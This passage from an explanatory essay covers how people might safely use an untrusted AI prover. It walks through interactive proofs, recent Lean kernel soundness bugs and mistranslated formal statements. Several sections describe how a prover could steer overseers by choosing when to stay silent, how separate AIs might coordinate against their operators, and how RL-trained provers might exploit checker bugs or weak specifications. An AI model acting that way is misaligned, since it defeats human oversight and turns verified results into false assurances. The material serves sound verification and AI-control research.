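| Does any solution start with 010? | no | 011 |

The same method works for the puzzle with 1,000 variables, once people know it has a solution. They ask whether any solution has *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0. If so, they fix *x*<sub>1</sub> at 0, and otherwise at 1. Then they ask whether any solution with that value of *x*<sub>1</sub> has *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and so on. After 1,000 questions they have a complete solution, and if every answer came with a valid proof, the prover had no influence over which one. For a mathematical proof, they would first find the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 20 questions if the limit is a million symbols.

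Requiring the alphabetically first correct answer stops the prover from searching among the correct answers for the worst one, but the first answer can still be harmful. Christiano imagined that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case the alphabetically first cure probably would too.

### When silence counts as "no"

Christiano had described the same procedure in 2010, including the alphabetical order, but his version could not verify a "no" answer. A prover can show that a solution starting with 0 exists by giving one to the checker, but it has no comparable way to show that none exists. Christiano's filter therefore reported "no" whenever it received no valid solution within ten minutes.

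In the example with three variables, this rule lets the prover decide the result. If it prefers 110, it gives no solution when people ask for one starting with 0, so they conclude that the first digit is 1. It again gives none for 10, then submits 110, a correct solution, when they ask about 11. A comment under the post points out that the AI can communicate bits of its own choosing because it doesn't have to prove a "no" answer.

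Christiano had tried to prevent this with rewards. He imagined putting each question to a new AI that wanted its own release above everything else, and destroying the AI if it failed to produce a solution. An AI that could answer would then always do so. In a comment on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky objected that the separate AIs might cooperate without contact, because each could predict that the others were in the same situation. Christiano replied that no AI would gain anything by sacrificing itself for the rest. He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all", though he thought the earlier article on encryption had held up surprisingly well.

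The follow-up also describes a much faster method that would extract a proof a trillion symbols long with about 80 questions. About 40 of them find the length. Each of the others adds a random constraint that about half of the remaining proofs satisfy, until only one proof is left. The filter can then let that proof through whole, because the prover has no other proof to choose. But this method also treats silence as "no". If the prover went silent early, people would stop adding constraints while several proofs still qualified, and the prover could choose among them.

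### Proving that no solution exists

To close the gap, the prover needs a way to prove the answer "no". Ordinary certificates can do this, but they may be enormous. Many SAT solvers can produce a proof by resolution, which combines two constraints that disagree about a variable. From "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *z*" it follows that "*y* or *z*". If the steps lead to both "*x*" and "not *x*", the puzzle has no solution. For some puzzles, even the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) mentions certificates of hundreds of terabytes in extreme cases.

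A better kind of certificate is unlikely to solve this. If every unsolvable puzzle had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, then NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ.

Interactive proofs get around this obstacle. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s. The program on the human side, called the verifier, exchanges messages with the prover and bases its questions on random numbers that the prover can't predict. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, give the two conditions that a protocol must satisfy:

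- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a tiny probability, however powerful it is.

As Fischer notes, a verifier that makes no random choices can't settle any question outside NP by conversing with a prover. With randomness, a polynomial-time verifier can check every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Adi Shamir proved this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, in the early 1990s. PSPACE includes perfect play in many generalised board games. It also includes Fischer's request for the first certificate, because a computer could go through all candidates in order, reusing the same memory for each.

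### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind the theorem is the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover show that a puzzle has no solutions without listing any combinations. The verifier first turns the puzzle into a polynomial by using 1 for true and 0 for false and replacing "not *x*" with 1 − *x*, "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with *x* + *y* − *xy*. The resulting polynomial *f* equals 1 on every solution and 0 on every other combination of zeros and ones. Its sum over all combinations is the number of solutions, so the prover has to show that this sum is 0.

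The polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the verifier looks for lies there. All calculations are modulo a prime *p*, which means that the only numbers are 0 to *p* − 1 and that *p* itself counts as 0. Mathematicians call this set a finite field, F, and write |F| for its size. If *f* has *n* variables, none with an exponent above *d*, the protocol runs as follows, according to the lecture notes MIT's *SumCheck* (2026):

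1. The prover states the total.
2. The prover sends a polynomial *g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) in one variable. It claims that this is what remains of the sum when the first variable stays open and the others run through all their zeros and ones.
3. The verifier checks that the degree of *g*<sub>1</sub> is at most *d* and that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) equals the stated total. Then it picks a random number *r*<sub>1</sub> from the field and sends it to the prover.
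4. The prover now has to defend the value *g*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>) as the sum over the other variables when the first is fixed at *r*<sub>1</sub>. It sends a polynomial *g*<sub>2</sub> for the second variable, and the verifier checks it in the same way.
5. After *n* rounds every variable has a random value. The verifier computes *f* at that single point and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

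Suppose the puzzle is "*x*<sub>1</sub> or *x*<sub>2</sub>", which has three solutions, and the prover claims that it has none. The polynomial is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and the arithmetic is modulo 7. The true *g*<sub>1</sub> is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover instead sends 5*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 6. These add up to 7, which is 0 modulo 7.

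The verifier picks *r*<sub>1</sub> = 3. The false polynomial gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7, while the true sum is 4, so the prover has to defend another false number. It sends 3*x* + 3, whose values 3 and 6 add to 9, or 2 modulo 7. This check passes too. The verifier picks *r*<sub>2</sub> = 2, for which the prover's polynomial again gives 2. But the verifier calculates 3 + 2 − 3 × 2 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7, so it rejects the claim.

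The lie would have survived only if the verifier had happened to pick a number at which the false polynomial agreed with the true one. In this example that number was 0 in both rounds. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most *d*/|F| in any round. Over *n* rounds, the probability that the verifier accepts a false total is at most

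*nd* / |F|.

The bound in the example is 2/7, which is too large to be useful, but real protocols use much larger primes. With *n* = 100, *d* = 10 and |F| = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, the bound is about 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. When people use the protocol to rule out solutions, the prime must also exceed the number of possible solutions, because otherwise a puzzle with exactly *p* solutions would appear to have none. For 100 variables, a prime above 2<sup>100</sup> is large enough and brings the error below 10<sup>−27</sup>.

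The bound holds for any prover, however intelligent, as long as it can't predict or influence the random numbers. The verifier doesn't have to understand the prover's strategy or judge its honesty. AI debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, also uses the idea of a weak judge and strong provers, but the judge has to follow the arguments.

### What the protocol costs an honest prover

The protocol is easy for the verifier but may be impossible for an honest prover to carry out. With 100 variables, calculating the first message directly means going through 2<sup>99</sup> combinations, about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>. Fischer wrote that he did not know how much work the protocol would add to solving the problem itself, and that if it added too much, the approach might fail or leave a careful team far behind its rivals.

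Computer scientists had already made progress on this for some kinds of computation. A 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which MIT describes as simpler than Shamir's, keeps the prover's work polynomial in the size of the original computation. It saves the verifier the most work when the computation can run mostly in parallel.

Later research tried to add interactive proofs to the methods that solvers actually use. Couillard and colleagues built a prover on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing logical formulas, and its overhead grew only in proportion to the work of solving the problem. The chance of error in their experiments was at most 10<sup>−10</sup>, and each repetition multiplies that bound by another 10<sup>−10</sup>. Czerner and colleagues later did something similar for the Davis-Putnam procedure, an early method based on resolution. They saw no practical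 use for the result yet because the procedure is several orders of magnitude slower than modern solvers.

In November 2026, *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, by Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, extended this to resolution proofs of any kind. On puzzles with up to 250 variables and 1,688 constraints, the prover needed about 150 times as long as the solver took to find the proof. At that rate, an hour of solving would require about six days of answering questions. For the larger puzzles, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional checker. By a speculative extrapolation, the prover and verifier would need to exchange only about 50 kilobytes to check a one-terabyte proof.

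This protocol needs two provers that can't communicate while the verifier questions them. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but if one learns what the verifier asked the other, the guarantee fails. Czerner and colleagues note that a verifier can't check whether two provers are really independent, and conclude that such protocols offer safety but not security. They can catch a faulty solver, but people shouldn't rely on them against an attacker. The test version also assumed that the solver's output had the right format. These assumptions are weakest when the prover is dangerous.

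Whatever the protocol, the prover must also know the answer before it can prove it. To certify that it has the shortest proof of a hard theorem, it has to rule out every shorter one. Christiano doubted that even a brilliant AI could do this for the Riemann hypothesis, so he asked only for the shortest proof the AI could find. An AI might manage that, but it partly controls what it "can find". Fischer's request removes that control but may be impossible to fulfil for many important theorems.

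### The freedom to say nothing

In Fischer's construction, every "yes" and every "no" comes with a proof, so the prover can't give a false answer except with negligible probability. It can still decline to answer, and no protocol can rule this out, because people have to allow for questions that the prover really can't solve.

The number of possible outcomes limits how much a prover can convey in this way. Suppose people ask about the puzzle with 1,000 variables and stop at the first question that goes unanswered. The prover can fall silent at any of the 1,000 questions or answer them all, so there are 1,001 outcomes, and its choice conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 1,001, or about 10, bits. If people continue after a silence, the prover can choose whether to answer each question. It can then convey up to one bit per question, or 1,000 bits in all, as many as the solution itself contains.

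Fischer worried that a capable planner could use these bits to guide people towards a plan that suits it. Even if everything it told them was true, it could withhold some answers and so lead them to ask different questions. He called this "a potentially fatal obstacle" and offered some partial remedies.

People could choose which AIs to run, and shut down or modify any they suspect of holding back. To detect this, they could give several AIs problems of varying difficulty and see which ones fail on problems they should be able to solve. The test works only if people can judge in advance how hard a problem is, which is difficult for exactly the questions that need a superhuman prover. Several AIs might also give no answer to the same question, as Yudkowsky's objection to Christiano suggests.

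Timing has a simpler remedy. The box reports the result only after a fixed period, and it treats a late answer as no answer. Easy questions then take as long as hard ones, and people lose any solution that arrives just after the deadline.

Fischer's last suggestion is that people decide in advance which question will follow each possible response. If they also stop at the first silence, the puzzle has only 1,001 possible outcomes, and they can think through the consequences of each one. But then a single question the prover honestly can't answer ends the session with an incomplete solution. A plan that continues after silences is more useful but soon has too many branches for anyone to examine. Fischer also conceded that committing to the questions in advance might be a severe handicap, because people would have to work out for themselves a strategy that leads to a pivotal act.

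## Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Every arrangement for using an untrusted prover depends on a program that checks whether proofs are valid, even if people see only its one-bit output. Someone who accepts a theorem without reading its proof is trusting that program and everything it runs on. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems, which gives some evidence of how far this trust is justified.

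### From statement to verdict

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. It treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type, as *Construction-Verification* explains. In ordinary programming, a type is a label such as "integer" or "text", and a type-checker rejects a program that puts text where an integer belongs. In Lean, a program of type "*A* implies *B*" turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. Writing such a program proves the implication, and checking the proof means checking the program's type.

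A two-line theorem, adapted from *Lean (proof assistant)*, shows how this works:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨x, y⟩ => ⟨y, x⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The first line is the statement, that if *A* and *B* both hold then *B* and *A* both hold. The second line is the proof term, the program that proves it. It takes a proof *x* of *A* and a proof *y* of *B* and returns them in the opposite order. Apart from some technical detail, the kernel goes through it like this:

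1. The statement has to make sense. Since *A* and *B* are propositions, *A* ∧ *B* and *B* ∧ *A* are propositions too, and so is the implication between them.
2. The proof of an implication has to be a function. This term is one, and its input has type *A* ∧ *B*.
3. A proof of *A* ∧ *B* consists of a proof of each half, so *x* has type *A* and *y* has type *B*.
4. The output has to prove *B* ∧ *A*, so its first half must have type *B*. That half is *y*, which does.
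5. The second half must have type *A*. That half is *x*, which does.
6. The whole term therefore has type *A* ∧ *B* → *B* ∧ *A*. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If somebody writes ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ for the output instead, the check fails at step 4, because *x* proves *A* and not *B*.

Some proofs also require the kernel to calculate. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in *Lean*. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a number *k* for which 3 = 2*k* + 1. The kernel calculates the right-hand side, so it accepts the proof with *k* = 1 and rejects it with *k* = 2, which gives 5.

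People rarely write proof terms by hand. They give Lean commands called tactics, which build the term, and one powerful tactic proves the swap theorem in a single word. A tactic can be complicated, full of bugs or written by an AI without doing harm, as long as the kernel checks the term it produces.

### The trusted base

Lean translates every proof into a minimal language so that only a small program, the kernel, has to check it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives trustworthiness as the reason for this design. But the kernel is only one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked theorem to be trustworthy.

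| Part | Why it has to be right | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | If they contradict each other, every statement has a proof | three standard axioms |
| Kernel | It accepts or rejects the proof | several thousand lines of C++ |
| Translation from readable text | It could turn the statement into a different one | much larger than the kernel |
| Compiler, runtime and libraries | They turn the kernel's code into a running program | up to millions of lines |
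| Hardware | A faulty chip can change a result | billions of transistors |

The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, is only about 500 lines long. A specialist can read a program of that length, or even one of a few thousand lines, very carefully, but nobody can read the Riemann proof that way.

Errors in translation matter mainly for the statement. If Lean garbles a proof, the kernel will almost certainly reject it, but if Lean garbles the statement, the kernel will check a proof of the wrong theorem. The lower rows of the table are enormous, but everything else that people do with computers tests them too. Even so, they are not free of relevant bugs. Lean uses a library called GMP to calculate with very large numbers, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) requires a recent version of it because bugs in older ones could lead to false results. (Lean FRO is the non-profit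 that develops Lean.)

Users can run one command to list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. A legitimate proof should need at most the three standard axioms, which let mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and merge objects they have declared equivalent. If an author has left a gap, the list includes a special axiom that fills gaps. It includes another if the proof relies on the output of compiled code. Running compiled code is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but people must then trust the compiler too.

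### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, consisting of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not fully certify it and would not be able to in the future. The full proof still appeared in 2006.

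Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the conjecture. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), a progress report, lists errors in the original proof and describes how the team divided the work among three proof assistants. They used HOL Light for the proof's text and geometry, Coq for the inequalities, and Isabelle for linear programming and for listing the possible arrangements as graphs. They hoped to eventually bring everything into a single system.

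The team finished in August 2014, after about 20 work-years. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), an ordinary processor can check the main statement in about five hours. That statement reduces the conjecture to three long calculations, which need separate checks. The proof uses both HOL Light and Isabelle, so no single kernel has checked all of it, and people also have to trust that the part proved in Isabelle means the same thing in HOL Light.

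After Flyspeck, belief in the theorem depended on two kernels that mathematicians had used for years on other problems, rather than on whether twelve referees had missed something. The people who wrote the formal proof also understood the mathematics and wanted to find any mistakes in it.

### False theorems that passed

Proof assistants sometimes accept false statements. HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar have each had a version in which it was possible to prove a contradiction. Such a fault is called a soundness bug. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone who can prove that 0 = 1 can also prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Lawrence Paulson, who originally developed Isabelle, admitted in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that for all he knew someone might find a monstrous new bug tomorrow.

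The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean project's account of what had gone wrong. When the kernel handles certain definitions, it generates a second definition from the first. Some parts of the original disappear in the process, and the kernel never checked the parts that disappeared. A malformed expression could therefore sit there unnoticed. Nanoda did check that place, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the expression happened to be one that this version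 accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

This was one of at least five soundness bugs that Lean FRO fixed in less than two months. In the table, lean4lean is a third checker, and comparator is a tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

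| Fix released | The fault | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel missed an error that a hostile program could exploit if it ran in the same process | Comparator kept such programs away from the kernel |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped parts of some definitions (the Collatz bug) | Comparator did not help; current nanoda did; lean4lean had the same bug |
| 14 September | Some results depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
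| 14 September | The kernel let a malformed expression past one of its safeguards | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably didn't have the bug |
| 14 September | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

AI helped find most of these. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits the first to Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three September bugs, using the company's internal models. The security firm Trail of Bits also used GPT-5.6 to find a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the firm using this fault to make Lean display its usual tick marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, in another part of the trusted base.

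Lean FRO notes that the September bugs all required a deliberately constructed input. They were a danger to people who check proofs from strangers, but not to mathematicians working on their own. Besides fixing the bugs, the developers added other precautions. For instance, the kernel now checks rules that it generated itself and previously accepted without checking.

### Checking a proof from a hostile author

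Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts every unreviewed AI proof as malicious. For honest proofs, checking the tick marks in the editor and the axioms is usually enough. The tool lean4checker runs the stored proofs through the kernel again and catches simple tricks, such as adding a theorem without having the kernel check it.

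A determined attacker has a more direct method, because tactics are programs that can do anything on the computer that runs them. Opening a hostile Lean file could give its author control of the machine before the kernel has checked any of it. Running an isolated prover's output on a computer outside the isolation would therefore defeat the purpose of isolating the prover.

Comparator deals with this by keeping the author's code apart from the check:

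1. In a trusted file, people write the statement they want proved.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof term as plain data, which can't run as a program.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of that data and runs the proof through the kernel.
5. It confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

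Lean FRO's guide originally had comparator use only the official kernel, so the Collatz bug could get past comparator. A later edition, *The Lean Language Reference*, adds external checkers to the recommended procedure and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for that procedure.

Several external checkers now exist. In June, Lean FRO (2026) listed the official kernel in C++, two independent kernels in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* runs such checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

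Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a checker in Lean itself, which let him prove parts of the checker correct. It takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

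Most of these defences were used on the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof relied on only the three standard axioms. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that nanoda then accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean also accepted it, after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps for five files. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that on 22 November, a day after the Lean community had certified the proof, he was still rerunning the full export through the official kernel. A failure in this last check would be surprising after so many others had succeeded.

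### Does the record carry over?

Lean's reputation for reliability comes mostly from its use by people who wanted their proofs to be correct. Their mistakes could get past the kernel only by accidentally hitting one of its bugs, which hardly ever happens. A prover trained to get proofs accepted may instead learn to look for bugs. Exploiting one is the only way to get a false theorem accepted, and may be the easiest way to get a very hard true one accepted.

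Two people have bet on whether this will happen. One of them, Max, predicts in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit such bugs. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks a program can check, that theorem proving is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He suspects it may already have happened, since OpenAI might have come across some of its bugs during training. Lean FRO attributes the September bugs to "AI adversarial testing", which sounds more like a deliberate search. Either way, the models could find the bugs, so a prover would not need to be superhuman to cheat an unprotected kernel.

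Using several checkers helps less against such a prover than against honest mistakes. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one in a million of the faulty proofs that honest people write, and their bugs are unrelated. About one faulty proof in a trillion would get past both. But a prover that chooses what to submit needs only one file that both accept, and the Collatz file was one. Checkers may also share bugs. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had copied that part of the official design, and nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from September. Extra checkers do make cheating harder, especially if people keep one secret so that the prover can't study it.

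The best reply is that trust in a kernel can rest on a proof that it follows the rules of Lean's logic, rather than on its record. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those that a hostile prover might design, and people can check it with several kernels before they run the dangerous prover. People would have to write this proof themselves, or it would at least have to be short enough for them to follow, because otherwise they would be relying on one unread AI proof to justify another.

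Even with a verified checker, people have to take some things on trust. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that Lean's axioms can't be used to prove that they are free of contradiction, unless they do contradict each other. Few mathematicians worry about this. The software that the checker runs on is a more practical concern. The September bug in Lean's runtime was in the code that manages memory, so it could have affected a checker whose own code was perfect. A proof about the checker rules out such errors only if it also covers the runtime, the compiler and the processor. Otherwise people have to run different checkers on different machines and hope that no single trick works on all of them.

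On balance, the old record does not apply well here, but the method can still work. A kernel of a few thousand lines contains a limited number of bugs, and the AI systems that could exploit them can also help people find and remove them. People who need to rely on a theorem can also wait, and recheck the stored proof whenever somebody improves a checker. Arbital's box prevents this by discarding each proof, so if somebody later finds a bug in its checker, nobody can tell whether the prover used it.

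## Proving the right statement

Even with a sound proof checker, people have to read the statement being proved. If the specification is wrong, the checker accepts a correct proof of something nobody wanted, and everyone who uses the theorem inherits the mistake.

### A specification for sorting

Suppose people want a program that sorts lists of numbers, and a proof that it works. They write the specification "for every input, the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, and the proof of this is short and correct.

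The obvious repair is to add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. But then a program may still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], since both lists contain 1 and 3 and nothing else. The specification has to count:

```
theorem sort_correct (l : List Nat) :
  InOrder (sort l) ∧ ∀ n, count n (sort l) = count n l
```

Here `count n l` is the number of times *n* occurs in the list *l*, and ∀ means "for every". The table shows which outputs each version allows when the input is [3, 1, 3].

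| Output | In order | In order, same numbers | In order, same counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| [1, 3] | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| [3, 1, 3] | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| [1, 3, 3] | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Someone who understands the two conditions in the last version doesn't need to know how the program sorts, but does need to notice what the conditions leave out. They completely determine the output but don't limit the running time. A program could satisfy them by trying every possible order until it finds the right one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, so at a billion orders per second this could take 77 years.

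An honest programmer would not submit the program that returns an empty list, because programmers know what sorting is for. But a prover that searches for any program with an acceptable proof may well find that program first, because it is the easiest. Specifications that work well enough between colleagues can therefore fail with an untrusted prover.

### When Lean's symbols mean something else

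A formal statement can also look right but mean something different from what its writer intended. The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so 2 − 3 has no answer among them. Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, and for 2 − 3 it returns 0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar conventions: 2/0 and the square root of −1 are both 0.

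Some true statements become false under these rules. In ordinary arithmetic (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, but in Lean's natural numbers (2 − 3) + 3 = 3. It is more dangerous when a demanding statement becomes trivially true. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can overdraw an account, and somebody writes the condition as

*balance* − *withdrawal* ≥ 0.

If both amounts are natural numbers, this holds for every program, including one that pays out 300 from an account containing 200. The bank should have used integers, which include negative numbers, or written *withdrawal* ≤ *balance*.

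Google DeepMind maintains a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean. The paper describing it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), gives further examples. One was a definition meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as *x*² + *x* + 1. But Lean also assigns this polynomial a coefficient of 0, which is even, for *x*³ and every higher power. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any claim of the form "every such polynomial has property P" would have been true. The expression 1/2 × 2 can also have two values. With fractions it equals 1, but with natural numbers it equals 0, because division rounds 1/2 down to 0.

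Programs can search for some of these traps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran these programs on 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,300 statements in all. The programs produced 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction. Many of the subtraction warnings are harmless, because they mean only that a program couldn't prove the subtraction safe. In 398 cases, however, the programs proved there was a fault, for example by finding a counterexample or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Half of those cases came from a single collection whose problems were declared as axioms, so a prover could "prove" each one by citing it. The versions also overlap, so these counts aren't an error rate.

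### How often people and machines mistranslate

A better measure comes from miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers have used for years to compare provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared every problem in ordinary language with its Lean version, found discrepancies in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the Lean statements had been impossible to prove, and many others were much easier than the original problems.

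Google DeepMind's collection does better, probably because a person with the relevant expertise has to review every contribution. An audit of 100 of its statements still found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had minor changes that left the problem at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Contributors have fixed 291 misstatements so far. In 252 of them, the ordinary-language version was accurate and explicit, but somebody had translated it wrongly.

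Ospanov and colleagues also tested two AI systems that translate problems into Lean. Each system had up to 128 attempts per problem. An automatic judge then translated the Lean statement back into ordinary language and used a language model to check whether it matched the original. People who knew Lean checked the same translations.

| Translator | Correct according to the AI judge | Correct according to people |
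|---|---|---|
| Herald | 97% | 66% |
| Kimina | 98% | 89% |

When an AI has to write the statement as well as the proof, errors in either count. The best combination in the study translated problems with Kimina and proved them with Goedel-Prover-V2. Lean accepted its proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% of the problems had an accepted proof of a statement that matched the original question. Faults in the test set, miniF2F, caused much of the gap. On a corrected version, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

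*From 67% to 97%*, published by igorrivin in March 2026, reports a test of Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle is a prover that had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. It wrote a verified proof for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were correct. The result is self-published, and newer models probably translate problems into formal statements better, but it matches the earlier finding that a system can be much better at proving statements than at writing them.

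A statement that is impossible to prove wastes the prover's time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After people corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because it yields a checked theorem that people may think they can rely on.

Provers also prove a disproportionate number of weak statements. At the proportion found in the audit, 30 of 1,000 open problems would be weaker than intended. A prover that settles 1% of the faithful statements and half of the weak ones would produce about 10 proofs of faithful statements and 15 of weak ones. About 60% of its proofs would then answer the wrong question, although only 3% of the statements are wrong. *Formal Conjectures* similarly reports that when people inspect what the provers have proved or disproved,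 they mainly find misstatements.

### Open problems that were easier than intended

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website. They have become a favourite test for AI, and several early successes depended on exactly what Erdős had asked.

In November 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 without human help. In the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025), somebody asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, answered that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. The Lean version contained an assumption that didn't belong there, but Aristotle's proof hadn't used it. The original problem had a bigger fault, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle proved it. Mindplex's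 *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

Google DeepMind later tried the collection's Erdős problems systematically. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine of 353 formal statements for a few hundred dollars each, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. Two problems had to be reworded during the work because of the word "density".

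The density of a set is the share of the whole numbers that belong to it. People usually count how many of the first *N* numbers are in the set, divide by *N*, and see where the fraction settles as *N* grows. For some sets it never settles. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11% of the first 9 numbers, 58% of the first 19, 11% of the first 99 and 56% of the first 199. The fraction keeps swinging between values close to 1/9 and 5/9, so this set has no ordinary density, but it has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

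For Erdős problem 741, the choice between these meanings reverses the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that the system disproved the first part of the problem for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. They count the nine statements as belonging to seven Erdős problems, only four of which are unambiguously solved. All nine proofs are still valid, but mathematicians can disagree about which problems a proof settles even after a machine has checked it.

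Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what they meant by it. AlphaProof Nexus solved a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions, but only for functions whose values are real numbers. Green then told the team that he had meant functions with complex values. The researchers found a possible counterexample to that version by numerical experiment, and the system proved that the counterexample worked.

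The safest statements are those people wrote before anyone had a proof, because the prover could not have shaped them to suit its proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, Google DeepMind's collection already contained a formal statement, and a formal proof based on that statement confirmed the result. OpenAI used the collection's existing statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and changed only technical details such as notation.

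### Bugs in verified software

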